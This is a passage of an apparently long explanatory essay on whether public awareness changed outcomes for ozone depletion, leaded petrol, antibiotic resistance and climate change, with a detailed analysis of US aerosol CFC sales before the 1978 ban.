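# Did public awareness change outcomes for slow, diffuse global risks?

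## Four slow global risks and the question of awareness

Ozone depletion, leaded petrol, antibiotic resistance and climate change are hazards that people created over decades, mostly through ordinary activities such as spraying on deodorant, driving to work, taking antibiotics for a sore throat and heating a house. In each case, scientists or doctors saw the danger before most of the harm had occurred and warned the public. No country now allows leaded petrol in road vehicles, and the ozone layer is recovering. But drug-resistant infections kill more than a million people a year, and the world is on course for well over two degrees of warming. The evidence that public awareness explains the successes, or that a lack of it explains the failures, is patchier than many people believe.

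### What makes a risk slow and diffuse

A risk is slow when the harm comes years or decades after its cause. Relief also comes late. Ozone-destroying gases that governments outlawed long ago still seep out of old building insulation and landfills, as NASA noted in its account of the 2025 ozone hole. Nor can anyone judge the trend by comparing one year with the next. The 2025 hole over Antarctica was the fifth smallest since 1992, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reported in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Someone who saw only those two years would wrongly conclude that things had got much worse. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, attributed the size of the 2026 hole to weather, specifically an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that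 circles Antarctica and traps cold air. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-destroying gas as it did in 2000.

A risk is diffuse when many people contribute to it, many suffer from it, and little of the harm can be traced to any one act. No case of skin cancer can be traced to a particular can of hairspray. A city child with lead in their blood in 1975 had breathed exhaust from thousands of cars, each of which added an amount too small to measure. The four cases are not equally diffuse. Millions of people used ozone-destroying gases and lead additives, but a fairly small number of chemical companies made them, so a government could control them at the factory. By contrast, doctors prescribe antibiotics in millions of consulting rooms, and nearly every part of an economy uses fossil fuels.

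The argument for warning the public about such risks is partly that people cannot detect them for themselves. Detecting a thinner ozone layer, unlike a flood, takes an instrument. The argument is also political. Firms and consumers bear the costs of acting now and know what they are losing, while the benefits come later, to people who mostly do not know they will benefit, some of them not yet born. A minister who acts hears complaints at once and may never hear any thanks. Courts offer little help because a victim can seldom show whose emissions did the damage. On this reasoning, only pressure from a large, informed public can overcome these obstacles, and a warning starts that pressure.

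The argument is plausible, but each step can fail. People may hear the warning and not care, or care and do nothing. Officials may act on expert advice with little public attention, or a cheap replacement may make the hazard obsolete even if no one is alarmed. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*, Andersen, Rockström and colleagues are confident that consumer boycotts motivated the first national bans. Several of them are veterans of the ozone treaty's institutions, so they know the history very well but also have reason to be proud of it.

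### The four risks

**Ozone depletion.** Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, largely because these gases are so stable. But that stability also lets CFCs last long enough for air currents to carry them to the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres up, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning in 1974 and called for a boycott of CFC aerosols. The United States, Canada, Sweden, Norway and a few other countries then banned or restricted these sprays. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported the hole over Antarctica, and governments agreed the Vienna Convention, a framework for cooperation. The Montreal Protocol,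 the treaty that phased out CFCs and related gases, followed in 1987 and took effect in January 1989. Its Ozone Secretariat said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly. WMO expects it to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Those dates come from a 2022 assessment, whose full successor is due at the end of 2026, and they may be optimistic. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that little escapes. Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimated that typically 3.6 per cent of production leaks, compared with 0.5 per cent in their reference case, and calculated that this leakage could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

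**Leaded petrol.** Thomas Midgley, an early pioneer of CFCs, also invented leaded petrol. Refiners began adding lead in the 1920s because it stopped engines from "knocking" and made them run more smoothly. The lead came out of the exhaust into city air. It raises blood pressure, damages the kidneys and, worst of all, impairs children's brain development. People worried about it almost from the start, but Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* describes how those worries were quickly dismissed for lack of measurements, and how clinical evidence built up only from 1969. The psychologist Herbert Needleman then measured the lead in children's teeth and found that children with more of it did worse at school. Many countries started to cut the lead content of petrol in the 1970s, and in 1986 Japan became the first to ban it outright. Progress then varied by region. In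 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched a campaign to end the use of leaded petrol, nearly every country in sub-Saharan Africa still used it; by 2006 none did. Algeria was the last country to give it up, in 2021. No country now permits it in road vehicles, although some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

**Antibiotic resistance** is the ability of bacteria to survive drugs that used to kill them. In a large population of bacteria, a few may carry a trait that protects them. A course of antibiotics kills the rest and leaves the survivors room to multiply, and many bacteria can also pass the protective genes to others, sometimes of a different species. Even careful use therefore breeds some resistance, though less than careless use does. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned the public in 1945, when the drug had barely reached civilian patients. Countries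 introduced prescribing rules at various dates, but a worldwide response took seventy years. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a global action plan in 2015, and in 2024 the UN General Assembly committed countries to reducing the toll by 2030. WHO says that resistance now causes more than one million deaths a year, as The Straits Times reported in *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). A study in *The Lancet*, summarised in EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026), projects 39.1 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, or about 1.5 million a year. These totals come from models and may be too low. The vaccine alliance Gavi, in *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths*, described a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries in which resistance accounted for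 a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than modelling had suggested.

**Climate change.** Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases let sunlight in and slow the escape of heat. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends more on the running total of emissions than on any one year's. Every five years at the current rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to the UNEP findings in Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. Physicists understood the principle in the nineteenth century, and scientists raised the alarm several times after that, but the warning reached a mass audience in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that the warming had begun. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for richer countries, in 1997, and the Paris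 Agreement in 2015. The Paris goal is to hold warming well below 2°C while pursuing 1.5°C. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, and current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, according to UNEP's summary of its October 2026 stocktaking, which the blog Desdemona Despair reprinted in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Returning to 1.5°C by 2100, after a period above it, would take a 45 per cent cut in emissions between 2025 and 2035. Countries' new pledges, if carried out in full, would deliver a cut of 11 to 15 per cent. UNEP added that solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and that there is evidence that climate policies are reducing emissions.

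### Four things that "awareness" can mean

People use the phrase "raising awareness" for several different achievements, and much of the disagreement about whether it works comes from confusing them. *Awareness*, in the strict sense, is the share of the public that knows of a risk and roughly what causes it. *Salience* is how high the risk ranks among people's concerns at a given time. It can fall while awareness stays the same. For example, a recession can push climate change down people's list of concerns without making them forget what carbon dioxide does. *Mobilisation* is organised action by members of the public, such as boycotts, petitions, protests or voting on the issue. *Outcome* is what finally matters, namely emissions, exposure, resistance or illness, and does not include changes in attitudes or laws.

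Any of these can change without the next. Suppose a health ministry runs a television campaign about antibiotics. Most adults can now say that overuse makes the drugs stop working, but when pollsters ask what worries them, they still name prices, crime and hospital queues. Awareness has risen without salience. The following winter, a resistant infection kills several patients in one hospital, and the subject leads the news for a month. Still, nobody organises, because there is no obvious product to boycott and sick people want the medicine. Eventually some bereaved families form a group and win a national action plan, but the ministry never funds it and resistance keeps rising.

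The campaign and the families are invented, but the unfunded plan is realistic. EconoTimes reported that 173 of the 183 countries in WHO's 2026 survey had a national plan on resistance, but just 22 per cent said they had both the necessary funding and full implementation.

Outcomes can also improve without public awareness. For example, a motorist who has never heard of lead poisoning buys unleaded petrol because the garage sells nothing else.

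### Three separate questions

The question "Did awareness work?" is therefore too coarse to answer. It helps to ask first whether awareness changed private behaviour, such as what people bought, what they asked their doctors for and how they travelled. The answer depends a lot on what alternatives were available. A shopper alarmed by the ozone news in 1975 could pick up a roll-on deodorant from the same shelf, while a driver in the 1950s who disliked the idea of lead in petrol had no such easy choice.

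Whether awareness changed policy is a separate and harder question. Ministers hear from scientists, manufacturers and other governments as well as from voters. The same discovery may also lead to both public concern and a new law, which would then appear together even if neither caused the other.

The ozone record shows how hard it is to tell whether new behaviour or new policy changed the outcome. Andersen and colleagues, who are not sceptical about the boycott, report that emissions of ozone-depleting gases grew steadily until 1975 and then held level until 1984. Aerosol use kept falling throughout that period, but producers made up the lost sales by promoting new uses in industries such as electronics and aerospace. From 1985 emissions rose fast again, until governments signed the Montreal Protocol. One can call the level decade a success because the earlier growth stopped, or a disappointment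 because millions of people changed their habits and total emissions did not fall. Which reading is right depends on what emissions would have been without the boycott, and sales data alone cannot establish that.

Policy also affects the outcome more directly in some of the four cases than in others. A ban on leaded petrol, once garages obey it, ends new lead from car exhausts almost immediately. The ban on CFCs is working, but over decades. With antibiotics the link looks weaker. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, compared antibiotic use with resistance across 114 countries between 2000 and 2018. They estimated that 10 per cent less use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance each year, a reduction of less than 4 per cent in a toll of more than a million. The estimate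 rests on comparisons between whole countries, which are an unreliable guide to what would happen if one country changed its habits, and the data from poorer countries are thin. But if it is anywhere near right, more than nine in ten of the deaths would still occur even if a public information campaign achieved the extraordinary result of cutting antibiotic use worldwide by a tenth.

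## How to tell whether awareness made a difference

The *counterfactual effect* of awareness is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For a change that either occurs or does not, such as a ban, the effect is a difference between two probabilities:

> effect = P(change given awareness) − P(change without awareness)

In an invented example, a parliament is considering a ban on a toxic solvent. At the current level of public alarm, the ban has a 60 per cent chance of passing within ten years. If the public had never heard of the solvent, the chance would have been 45 per cent. Awareness therefore raises the chance by 15 percentage points, and if the ban would save 1,000 lives, awareness saves 150 on average.

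A historian, by contrast, knows that the ban passed. In a hypothetical set of 100 identical countries with an alarmed public, 60 pass the ban, and 45 of those would have passed it anyway, assuming that alarm never stops a parliament from passing a ban. The chance that any one of these 60 bans depended on awareness is therefore 15 in 60, or a quarter. "Awareness added 15 points" and "there is a one-in-four chance that awareness was decisive" describe the same case and are easily confused.

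The phrase "without awareness" also needs a definition. For ozone, it could mean a world in which Molina and Rowland published their 1974 warning and newspapers ignored it, or one in which they never published it. Comparing history with the second world would credit the public with the effects of what scientists told officials directly. The first world is the better comparison for measuring the public's contribution, because it removes the publicity but keeps the science.

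With slow risks, the change would often have come eventually, so it is more useful to measure how much sooner awareness made it happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that refiners in some country add 1,000 tonnes of lead to petrol each year. The government bans the practice in 1990, but would have waited until 1994 if nobody had been worried. Awareness brought the ban forward by four years and kept 4,000 tonnes of lead out of the air. An analyst who checked only whether the country had a ban by 2000 would find no effect. Comparing the probability of a ban with and without awareness gives the same result as measuring the time gained, provided the analyst does this for every year and adds up the differences. For example, if awareness raises the probability that a ban is already in force by 20 percentage points in each of ten years, and makes no difference in any other year, it brings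 the ban forward by two years on average.

Few people have tried to put real numbers into the formula. Charlie Harrison did in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Hoping to learn whether protests against AI might work, Harrison estimated how much protests had contributed to restraining several technologies. The estimates were 5 to 25 percentage points for the domestic bans on CFCs in the late 1970s and 1 to 10 for the stricter international rules from 1990. These are low compared with Harrison's other estimates, such as 30 to 50 for Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops.

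Harrison says the estimates are one person's judgement after two to four hours of reading on each case, and discloses having taken part in several AI protests. The estimates cover only "protests", which include demonstrations, public advocacy and the work of campaign groups. This is roughly mobilisation, which is narrower than awareness. It excludes shoppers who switched to roll-on deodorant on their own, for example, so awareness as a whole could have had a larger effect than these ranges suggest.

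In the first version of the post, Harrison calculated the effect of protests as 100 per cent minus the probability that the change would have occurred without them. A commenter pointed out that this treats the change as certain once people had protested, but the fact that it happened doesn't show that it was certain. Suppose a ban had a 70 per cent chance without protests and a 75 per cent chance with them. The original formula gives an effect of 30 points, when the true effect is 5. It would still give 30 if the protests had made no difference or even lowered the chance. Harrison corrected the definition, but anyone who describes a ban as the natural end of a campaign can make the same mistake.

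### Four traps

Even with the right formula, nobody can observe what would have happened without awareness. People have to infer it from what they can observe, and that inference can go wrong in at least four ways.

Policy can itself raise awareness. A government that bans leaded petrol has to explain the ban to drivers and relabel the pumps, and a survey the next year will find that most drivers know lead is harmful. Someone who has only the survey and the law may wrongly conclude that awareness led to the ban. Holmberg (1997), in *Dynamic Opinion Representation*, observed that researchers usually ask how public opinion affects policy, and seldom how policy or the views of elites affect public opinion. Carefully dating awareness and policy helps, but newspaper archives, the most convenient record of awareness, may date public concern too late. Schoenfeld, Meier and Griffin (1979), in *Constructing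 a Social Problem*, found that the US daily press was fairly slow to take up environmentalism in the 1960s and 70s. Environmental claims seem to have started with interest groups, which spread them through personal contacts.

A scientific discovery, such as that of the ozone hole, can also influence the public and officials at the same time. Dates then do little to show whether public awareness made a difference, because both changes come after the discovery. A better test would compare countries whose officials read the same science but whose newspapers gave it very different amounts of coverage.

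The third trap is to study only famous successes. Harrison looked for technologies that people had restrained and that had attracted protests, and set aside cases in which protest played little part. This is a sensible way to find influential protests, but it cannot show how often protests fail or how often a technology loses out without any protest. A reader of the post raised the opposite worry, which Harrison accepted, that once a protest succeeds, the technology may seem to have been doomed from the start, so people forget that the protest mattered. Ozone, lead, antibiotics and climate change include failures as well as successes, but all four are famous, and a list of famous cases leaves out hazards that regulators dealt with quietly.

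Politicians may act before the public does. Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson (1995), in *Dynamic Representation*, distinguished two ways in which opinion can affect policy. Voters can replace the government, or politicians already in office can predict how current opinion will affect them at the next election and adjust in advance. They called the second mechanism "rational anticipation". Where it operates, the public can have a large effect even if historians find no petitions or marches.

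SPICE, a planned experiment on cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, shows why the order of events is not enough to judge whether campaigners made a difference. Its organisers postponed it on 26 September 2011. Later the same day, a campaign group published an open letter against it, which more than 50 organisations eventually signed. By Harrison's account, the organisers postponed partly because they expected such opposition, and partly because some of the project's engineers had applied for a patent, which created a conflict of interest. So the campaigners had more influence than the timeline suggests, but it would be an exaggeration to say they defeated the project.

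### The rival drivers

At least seven factors other than awareness could also have produced a change in outcomes, and each is worth checking in every case.

| Rival driver | How it could bring about the change | What one would expect to find if it did |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | A replacement becomes good enough that users switch anyway | Users switch when the replacement arrives, including in places where nobody is worried |
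| Producers' interests | Firms expect to gain from a rule, perhaps because they sell the replacement | Firms drop their opposition when their own prospects change |
| Expert networks | Scientists and officials who share a diagnosis persuade governments from the inside | Detailed advice and draft rules from before the public took an interest |
| Focusing events | A sudden, visible event or discovery forces the matter onto the agenda | A burst of official activity soon afterwards, even where there was no campaign |
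| National costs and benefits | A government calculates that acting pays, whatever other countries do | Official estimates of the gain, and early action by the countries with most to gain |
| Prices | The harmful product gets dearer or the alternative gets cheaper | Use follows price, with or without publicity |
| Technical requirements adopted for other reasons | Equipment meant to solve a different problem cannot work with the harmful product | The product disappears as the equipment spreads |

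The technical requirements matter a good deal in the case of lead, because leaded petrol ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers fitted to control other pollutants.

These drivers are only partly alternatives to awareness as an explanation. A chemical firm may have looked for a substitute because its customers were frightened. A focusing event such as the ozone hole works partly through the public, so it is a separate explanation only to the extent that governments would have reacted to the same news if the public hadn't known. In a 2019 addendum to a 2011 article on method, David Collier noted that explanations can exclude one another but can also operate side by side or contain one another. Finding that a chemical company had a profit motive therefore doesn't rule out awareness as a cause.

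### Reasons to expect a weak effect or a strong one

Three theories give some idea of what to expect before looking at any particular case.

The most pessimistic view comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group of rational, self-interested people will not voluntarily act to secure something that would benefit them all. Each member gets the benefit whether or not they help, and one person's help makes no noticeable difference. A small group may manage some joint action, and a large one can if it coerces its members or offers each of them a separate benefit, as American farm organisations did with insurance. Olson insisted that this holds even when everybody agrees on the goal and how to reach it. If he is right, informing people is not enough, and a handful of chemical manufacturers would be far easier to organise than several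 hundred million people who would each gain slightly from a thicker ozone layer.

Olson also acknowledged limits to the theory, and they partly cover environmental campaigns. Olson called it "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, which speak for people other than their own supporters. Nor does it rule out acts that require almost nothing of people. Olson's example came from Samuel Johnson, who thought the eighteenth-century English would not pay twenty shillings to bring back the exiled Stuart kings, but would vote for them twenty to one if a vote could do it. Voting and signing a petition take so little effort that people don't bother to weigh whether they are worth it. On this view, awareness should have its largest effects when people need to do very little, such as choose a different spray can, and its smallest when they need to give up the car.

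In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. At first, experts worry about a problem while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event causes both alarm and great confidence that society can fix the problem quickly. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem. They become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about it, and a newer problem replaces it in public attention. The old issue then lingers, with occasional revivals of interest.

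Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer much from it, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not intrinsically exciting. Climate change and antibiotic resistance fit that description well. But his theory allows for progress in two ways. Technical advances can sometimes remove a problem without anyone giving up much, although Downs warned that Americans assume this far too readily. And the agencies and programmes that governments set up during a period of public attention almost always outlast it, and often do some good. A short burst of alarm could therefore have a lasting effect if it left behind an institution that kept working, so it is important to look at what governments built during the peak as well as how long the peak lasted.

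The political scientist Christopher Wlezien offered a more flattering picture of the public. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that people compare the policy they have with the policy they want, and ask for more or less accordingly. In symbols:

> ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

Here R is the public's demand for more policy, P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the actual level, and Δ means the change from one year to the next. Suppose people want environmental protection at 70 on an invented scale and the government provides 50, so the demand for more is 20. If the government then raises protection to 65, the demand falls to 5, though nobody has become less informed or less concerned.

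This makes it hard to infer the public's influence from opinion polls. Demand for action may fall because people are bored, as Downs would expect, or because they got most of what they wanted. The model also suggests that public pressure weakens as governments respond to it. When Wlezien tested it on American surveys and budgets, the public reacted strongly to budget decisions on defence, weakly to those on social programmes taken together, and not detectably to those on the environment alone. He found no separate reaction to the money later spent. If people behave the same way over slow risks, they may relax when a government announces a programme, long before anyone knows whether it works. The environmental result suggests they may instead not notice the programme at all.

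A lot depends on whether people know which way policy is moving. In *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), a podcast from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Wlezien and Stuart Soroka reported that television and newspaper coverage is a good guide to the direction of national policy, and that the public as a whole responds to it. The model may suit some subjects better than others. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner apply it only to issues that divide the parties, and think that opinion on changing social values moves in long trends instead. Climate change in the United States looks like a party issue, but the spray-can issue of 1975 is harder to classify.

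### Process tracing

Theories of this kind describe what is likely. To find out what happened in a single case, historians and political scientists use *process tracing*, in which they test a causal claim by looking for the traces each rival explanation should have left in the record. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts these tests by whether an explanation must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it.

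Suppose the claim is that public alarm led a minister to ban a gas. A rise in newspaper coverage before the ban is a "straw in the wind", which makes the claim slightly more plausible but doesn't settle it. A "hoop" test is one that the claim has to pass. The minister must at least have had reason to think that the public cared or soon would, so the claim fails if the files show that nobody in government thought so. Passing does not prove the claim, because ministers often know that the public cares and act for other reasons. A "smoking gun" would be a private note in which the minister says that the department's scientists are unconvinced but that letters from voters have made the ban unavoidable. Such a note would strongly support the claim, but its absence would weaken the claim only a little, since most ministers do not write such notes. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation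 and eliminates the others, but according to BetterEvaluation, a site that advises on evaluation methods, such evidence is rarely available in practice.

Collier warns against applying the four categories rigidly, and later researchers have replaced them with degrees of probability. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that public pressure was or was not decisive, then finds a note in the archive that would be five times as likely to exist if the pressure was decisive. The odds move from even to five to one, or about 83 per cent. The hard part is choosing the multiplier, in this case five. Harrison recounts that after the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk closed, Kazakhstan's President Nazarbayev acknowledged that protests had been key to closing it. That is good evidence, but a politician who credits the public is also flattering voters, so his statement deserves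 a smaller multiplier than a confidential memo would. The same caution applies to campaigners' memoirs, and to companies that say they changed course out of concern for the planet.

### What other evidence can show

Process tracing works best on decisions that a few people made and wrote down. It is much less useful for studying the choices of millions of shoppers or patients, who don't record how they decided.

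Sales and prescribing records can show what people did and when, often precisely, but not why. A fall in sales after a warning could be due to the warning, a price rise or a better competing product. Comparing those sales with sales of a similar product that nobody warned about can help. Campaign evaluations usually have the same problem. If a health ministry runs advertisements about antibiotics and prescriptions then fall, evaluators still need to know whether prescriptions were already falling, and whether they fell just as much in a neighbouring country that ran no advertisements.

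Randomised trials come closest to showing what happens both with and without awareness. Researchers randomly choose which people or clinics receive information, so any later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce is an effect of that information. A trial can show how a letter affects a doctor's prescribing over a few months, but researchers can't randomly assign half the world's countries to thirty years of public concern about climate change. Even if a trial finds no change in individual behaviour, the same information might change what governments do if it spread through a whole society.

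Opinion statistics cover whole countries and decades, and can show whether policy tends to change after opinion does. But they can mislead when a discovery moved the public and policymakers at the same time, or when a politician acted before opinion changed. Natural experiments avoid part of this problem by using comparisons that chance or circumstance created. For example, rain may keep people away from a demonstration in one town while the next town stays dry, for reasons unrelated to local politics, and researchers can then compare what happened in the two places. This shows the effect of a somewhat larger demonstration in a country where everybody has already heard of the issue. The effect of people having heard of it in the first place could be much larger or much smaller, and this comparison can't measure it.

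## Aerosol sales before and after the ozone warning

Spray cans offer the clearest test of whether the ozone warning changed what people bought, because anyone could give them up the same day at almost no cost. In 1974 aerosols accounted for 62 per cent of the use of the two main CFCs in the United States, and 66 per cent across the industrial countries of the OECD, according to figures from the economist Peter Bohm. American use of CFCs in aerosols then dropped sharply, well before the federal ban. It is harder to say how much of the drop was due to public alarm, and how much it achieved while other uses of the same gases were growing.

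### How the warning reached shoppers

Molina and Rowland's paper drew little attention when *Nature* published it in June 1974. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) traces the public reaction back to a chemists' meeting later that year, where the two men called for an end to CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. At a press conference, they warned that losing even 10 per cent of the ozone could cause 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). CFC makers responded with full-page advertisements questioning the science, and one trade paper suggested that the chemists were Soviet agents.

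That November the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a group of environmental lawyers, petitioned for an immediate ban on the sprays, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975). In February 1975 an episode of the popular prime-time comedy *All in the Family* dramatised the danger CFCs posed to the ozone layer, according to the timeline in the 2025 paper by Andersen and colleagues.

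People who gave up sprays were acting on a prediction, since nobody had yet observed any damage. According to Resources, a magazine from a Washington research institute, past emissions had probably removed about half a per cent of the ozone, and natural fluctuations of up to 5 per cent either way would have hidden the loss.

It is unclear how many people knew of the ozone warning. An article from Dialogue Earth acknowledges that the opinion data on ozone are incomplete, but argues that even in the late 1980s the public was no more worried about ozone than it later was about climate change. A plot line in a hit comedy suggests that the writers expected a mass audience to follow it, but doesn't show how many people did. Awareness itself has to be inferred from what people and companies did.

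On 17 June 1975, Sam Johnson, chief executive of the household cleaner and polish maker SC Johnson, announced that the company had taken CFCs off its production lines. It ran full-page advertisements and promised a label reading "Contains no freon or other fluorocarbons claimed to harm the ozone layer." According to the company's own history, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, a fellow executive shouted that Johnson would ruin the industry.

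That history describes a worldwide ban made on principle, but British press coverage that July described a change to the American products only. CFC sprays made up less than 5 per cent of the firm's aerosol business in America and 20 per cent in Britain, so the decision cost it little at home. It may also have been good business. Shoppers could not tell by looking which cans contained CFCs, and worried ones might avoid them all, which would hurt a firm whose sprays were nearly all free of the gas. However, the company says it gave up a market-leading antiperspirant business in Britain, so profit may not be the whole explanation. The label would have been useless if customers had never heard of the ozone layer, so the firm, which had money at stake, evidently thought that many of them had.

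Bristol Myers, Mennen and Sherwin Williams announced their own withdrawals in July. By August, makers of CFC-free sprays were running campaigns against CFCs, spreading the chemists' warning as they competed for sales.

### The fall before the ban

*Resources* reported that world use of CFCs had grown by about 10 per cent a year through 1974, then fell by about 15 per cent from 1974 to 1975. All of that fall took place in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have dropped by about 30 per cent in a single year.

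The longer record comes from *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), a press release from the US Environmental Protection Agency. American spray cans released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a fall of 41 per cent. The first stage of the federal ban, which stopped companies making CFCs for most sprays, did not begin until October 1978. If aerosol releases had kept growing by 10 per cent a year, they would have reached about 750 million pounds in 1977; the actual figure was 60 per cent lower. But 10 per cent was the growth rate for all uses worldwide, so this comparison probably overstates the boycott's effect.

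These figures are hard to reconcile with Third Bit's blog post *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), which denies that millions of people switched to pump-action hairspray and credits the treaty instead. David Doniger, an NRDC lawyer, however, recalled in BackStory's history programme *Saving the Ozone Layer* that consumers moved very quickly to roll-ons and pump sprays. The 2018 history by Andersen and colleagues overstates the change by claiming that almost every American company abandoned CFCs before the federal ban. In 1977, spray cans were still releasing nearly three-fifths as much CFC as in 1973.

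The blog post is partly right, because the EPA total combines the effects of shoppers giving up sprays and manufacturers changing the gas inside them. Counts of cans help to separate the two. A group worried about the effects of inhaling sprays put American sales at three billion cans a year, according to *Aerosol Sprays* (1975), a news report in the New Zealand paper The Press. In May 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) put them at 2.4 billion. If both numbers are about right, Americans were buying a fifth fewer cans while releases of CFCs had fallen by two-fifths, so much of the fall came from manufacturers changing the gas. That same month a writer in Time wondered, prematurely, whether the spray can was dying out.

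### Recession, price and the coming ban

The American recession of late 1973 to early 1975 may have deepened the first year's fall in CFC use, as people saved money, but it is a poor explanation for the rest. Western Europe and Japan had recessions too, yet CFC use fell only in the United States. Recessions also tend to reduce sales of refrigerators and cars more than sales of deodorant, so the aerosol share of American CFC sales should have risen, but it dropped from 62 per cent in 1974 to 48 per cent in 1976. Releases from spray cans were still well down in 1977, when the economy had been growing for two years.

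Price is a better explanation. The CPSC noted that sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less, and SC Johnson says it saved millions of dollars by using propane and isobutane. But many manufacturers had been willing to pay more for CFCs because they gave a fine, even spray and, unlike these hydrocarbons, did not burn easily. Price alone would not explain why so many manufacturers changed their minds within months of a health scare, or why most European firms, which could buy the same hydrocarbons, did not. It does help explain why the change lasted, since a company that had refitted its factory to handle flammable gas had little reason to go back.

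Companies may also have begun looking for alternatives in case of a ban, though in the summer of 1975 they could not be sure one was coming. A federal task force had put off the decision until the National Academy of Sciences reported, and in July the safety commission turned down the NRDC's request for lack of evidence, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. But Oregon had just passed a state ban to take effect in 1977, and the task force had suggested that federal restrictions could start in January 1978 if the Academy confirmed the danger.

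From the autumn of 1976, the case that cuts were made in anticipation of regulation is much stronger. The Academy reported in September, federal agencies announced plans for a phase-out within weeks, and in November the safety commission reversed itself and granted the petition. Some of the cuts in 1977 were surely preparation for the expected rule. Even these cuts were not wholly separate from public awareness, because Oregon's legislators had presumably heard from worried voters.

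*Resources* attributed the 1975 drop to "adverse publicity". It did not test this explanation, but the explanation fits both the timing and the location of the drop, and no rival explanation fits both. The available figures are not enough to separate the effects of publicity and preparation in 1976 and 1977.

### What happened to total sales

A fall in aerosol use protects the ozone layer only if the same gas is not released from other products instead. The fullest record of sales by use is the UN climate secretariat's table *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (UNFCCC, 2002), which covers one of the two main aerosol gases. The figures below are in tonnes, with two kinds of foam added together.

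| Use of CFC-12 | 1976 | 1982 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | 237,275 | 116,029 | 114,266 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 127,823 | 155,809 | 219,063 |
| Foams | 14,969 | 36,333 | 68,212 |
| All other uses | 30,662 | 19,868 | 23,185 |
| Total | 410,729 | 328,039 | 424,726 |

Aerosol use halved between 1976 and 1982, a drop of about 121,000 tonnes. Total sales fell by only 83,000 tonnes because growth in other uses offset about a third of that drop. Aerosol use was almost the same in 1987 as in 1982, while use in refrigeration and foams kept growing, and by 1987 total CFC-12 sales were slightly higher than in 1976. The weakness of controls on a single use is that they leave every other use free to grow (UNEP workshop paper, 1986), and a boycott has the same weakness.

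Giving up spray cans did reduce total sales. If aerosol use had stayed at its 1976 level and other uses had grown as they did, sales in 1987 would have been about 548,000 tonnes, 29 per cent higher than they were. From 1977 to 1987 the difference adds up to 1.1 million tonnes, nearly three years of total sales at the 1976 rate. The running total matters more than the level in any one year because CFC-12 stays in the air for about a century. Spray cans also release their gas almost immediately, while a refrigerator may hold it for years.

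This calculation assumes that refrigeration and foams would have grown anyway. If producers pushed new uses because they had lost aerosol customers, as Andersen and colleagues say they did, part of the growth was a side effect of the boycott, and the true saving was smaller. But their examples are aerospace and electronics, which used a different gas, CFC-113. Home refrigerators and car air conditioners would probably have spread with rising incomes regardless of aerosol sales. My guess is that most of the saving was real, but the table can't confirm this.

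The table has other gaps. It begins in 1976, after the steep American fall of 1975, so it misses what was probably the boycott's largest effect. It covers only producers that reported their sales. It also gives world totals, which combine the effects of the boycott and the bans that followed. Aerosol sales of CFC-12 fell by 51,000 tonnes in 1977, before any national ban took effect, which was 42 per cent of the total decline to 1982. Most of the remaining 58 per cent came after the American ban began, and public concern accounts for that part only to the extent that it helped bring about the bans.

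### Europe, and the British boycott

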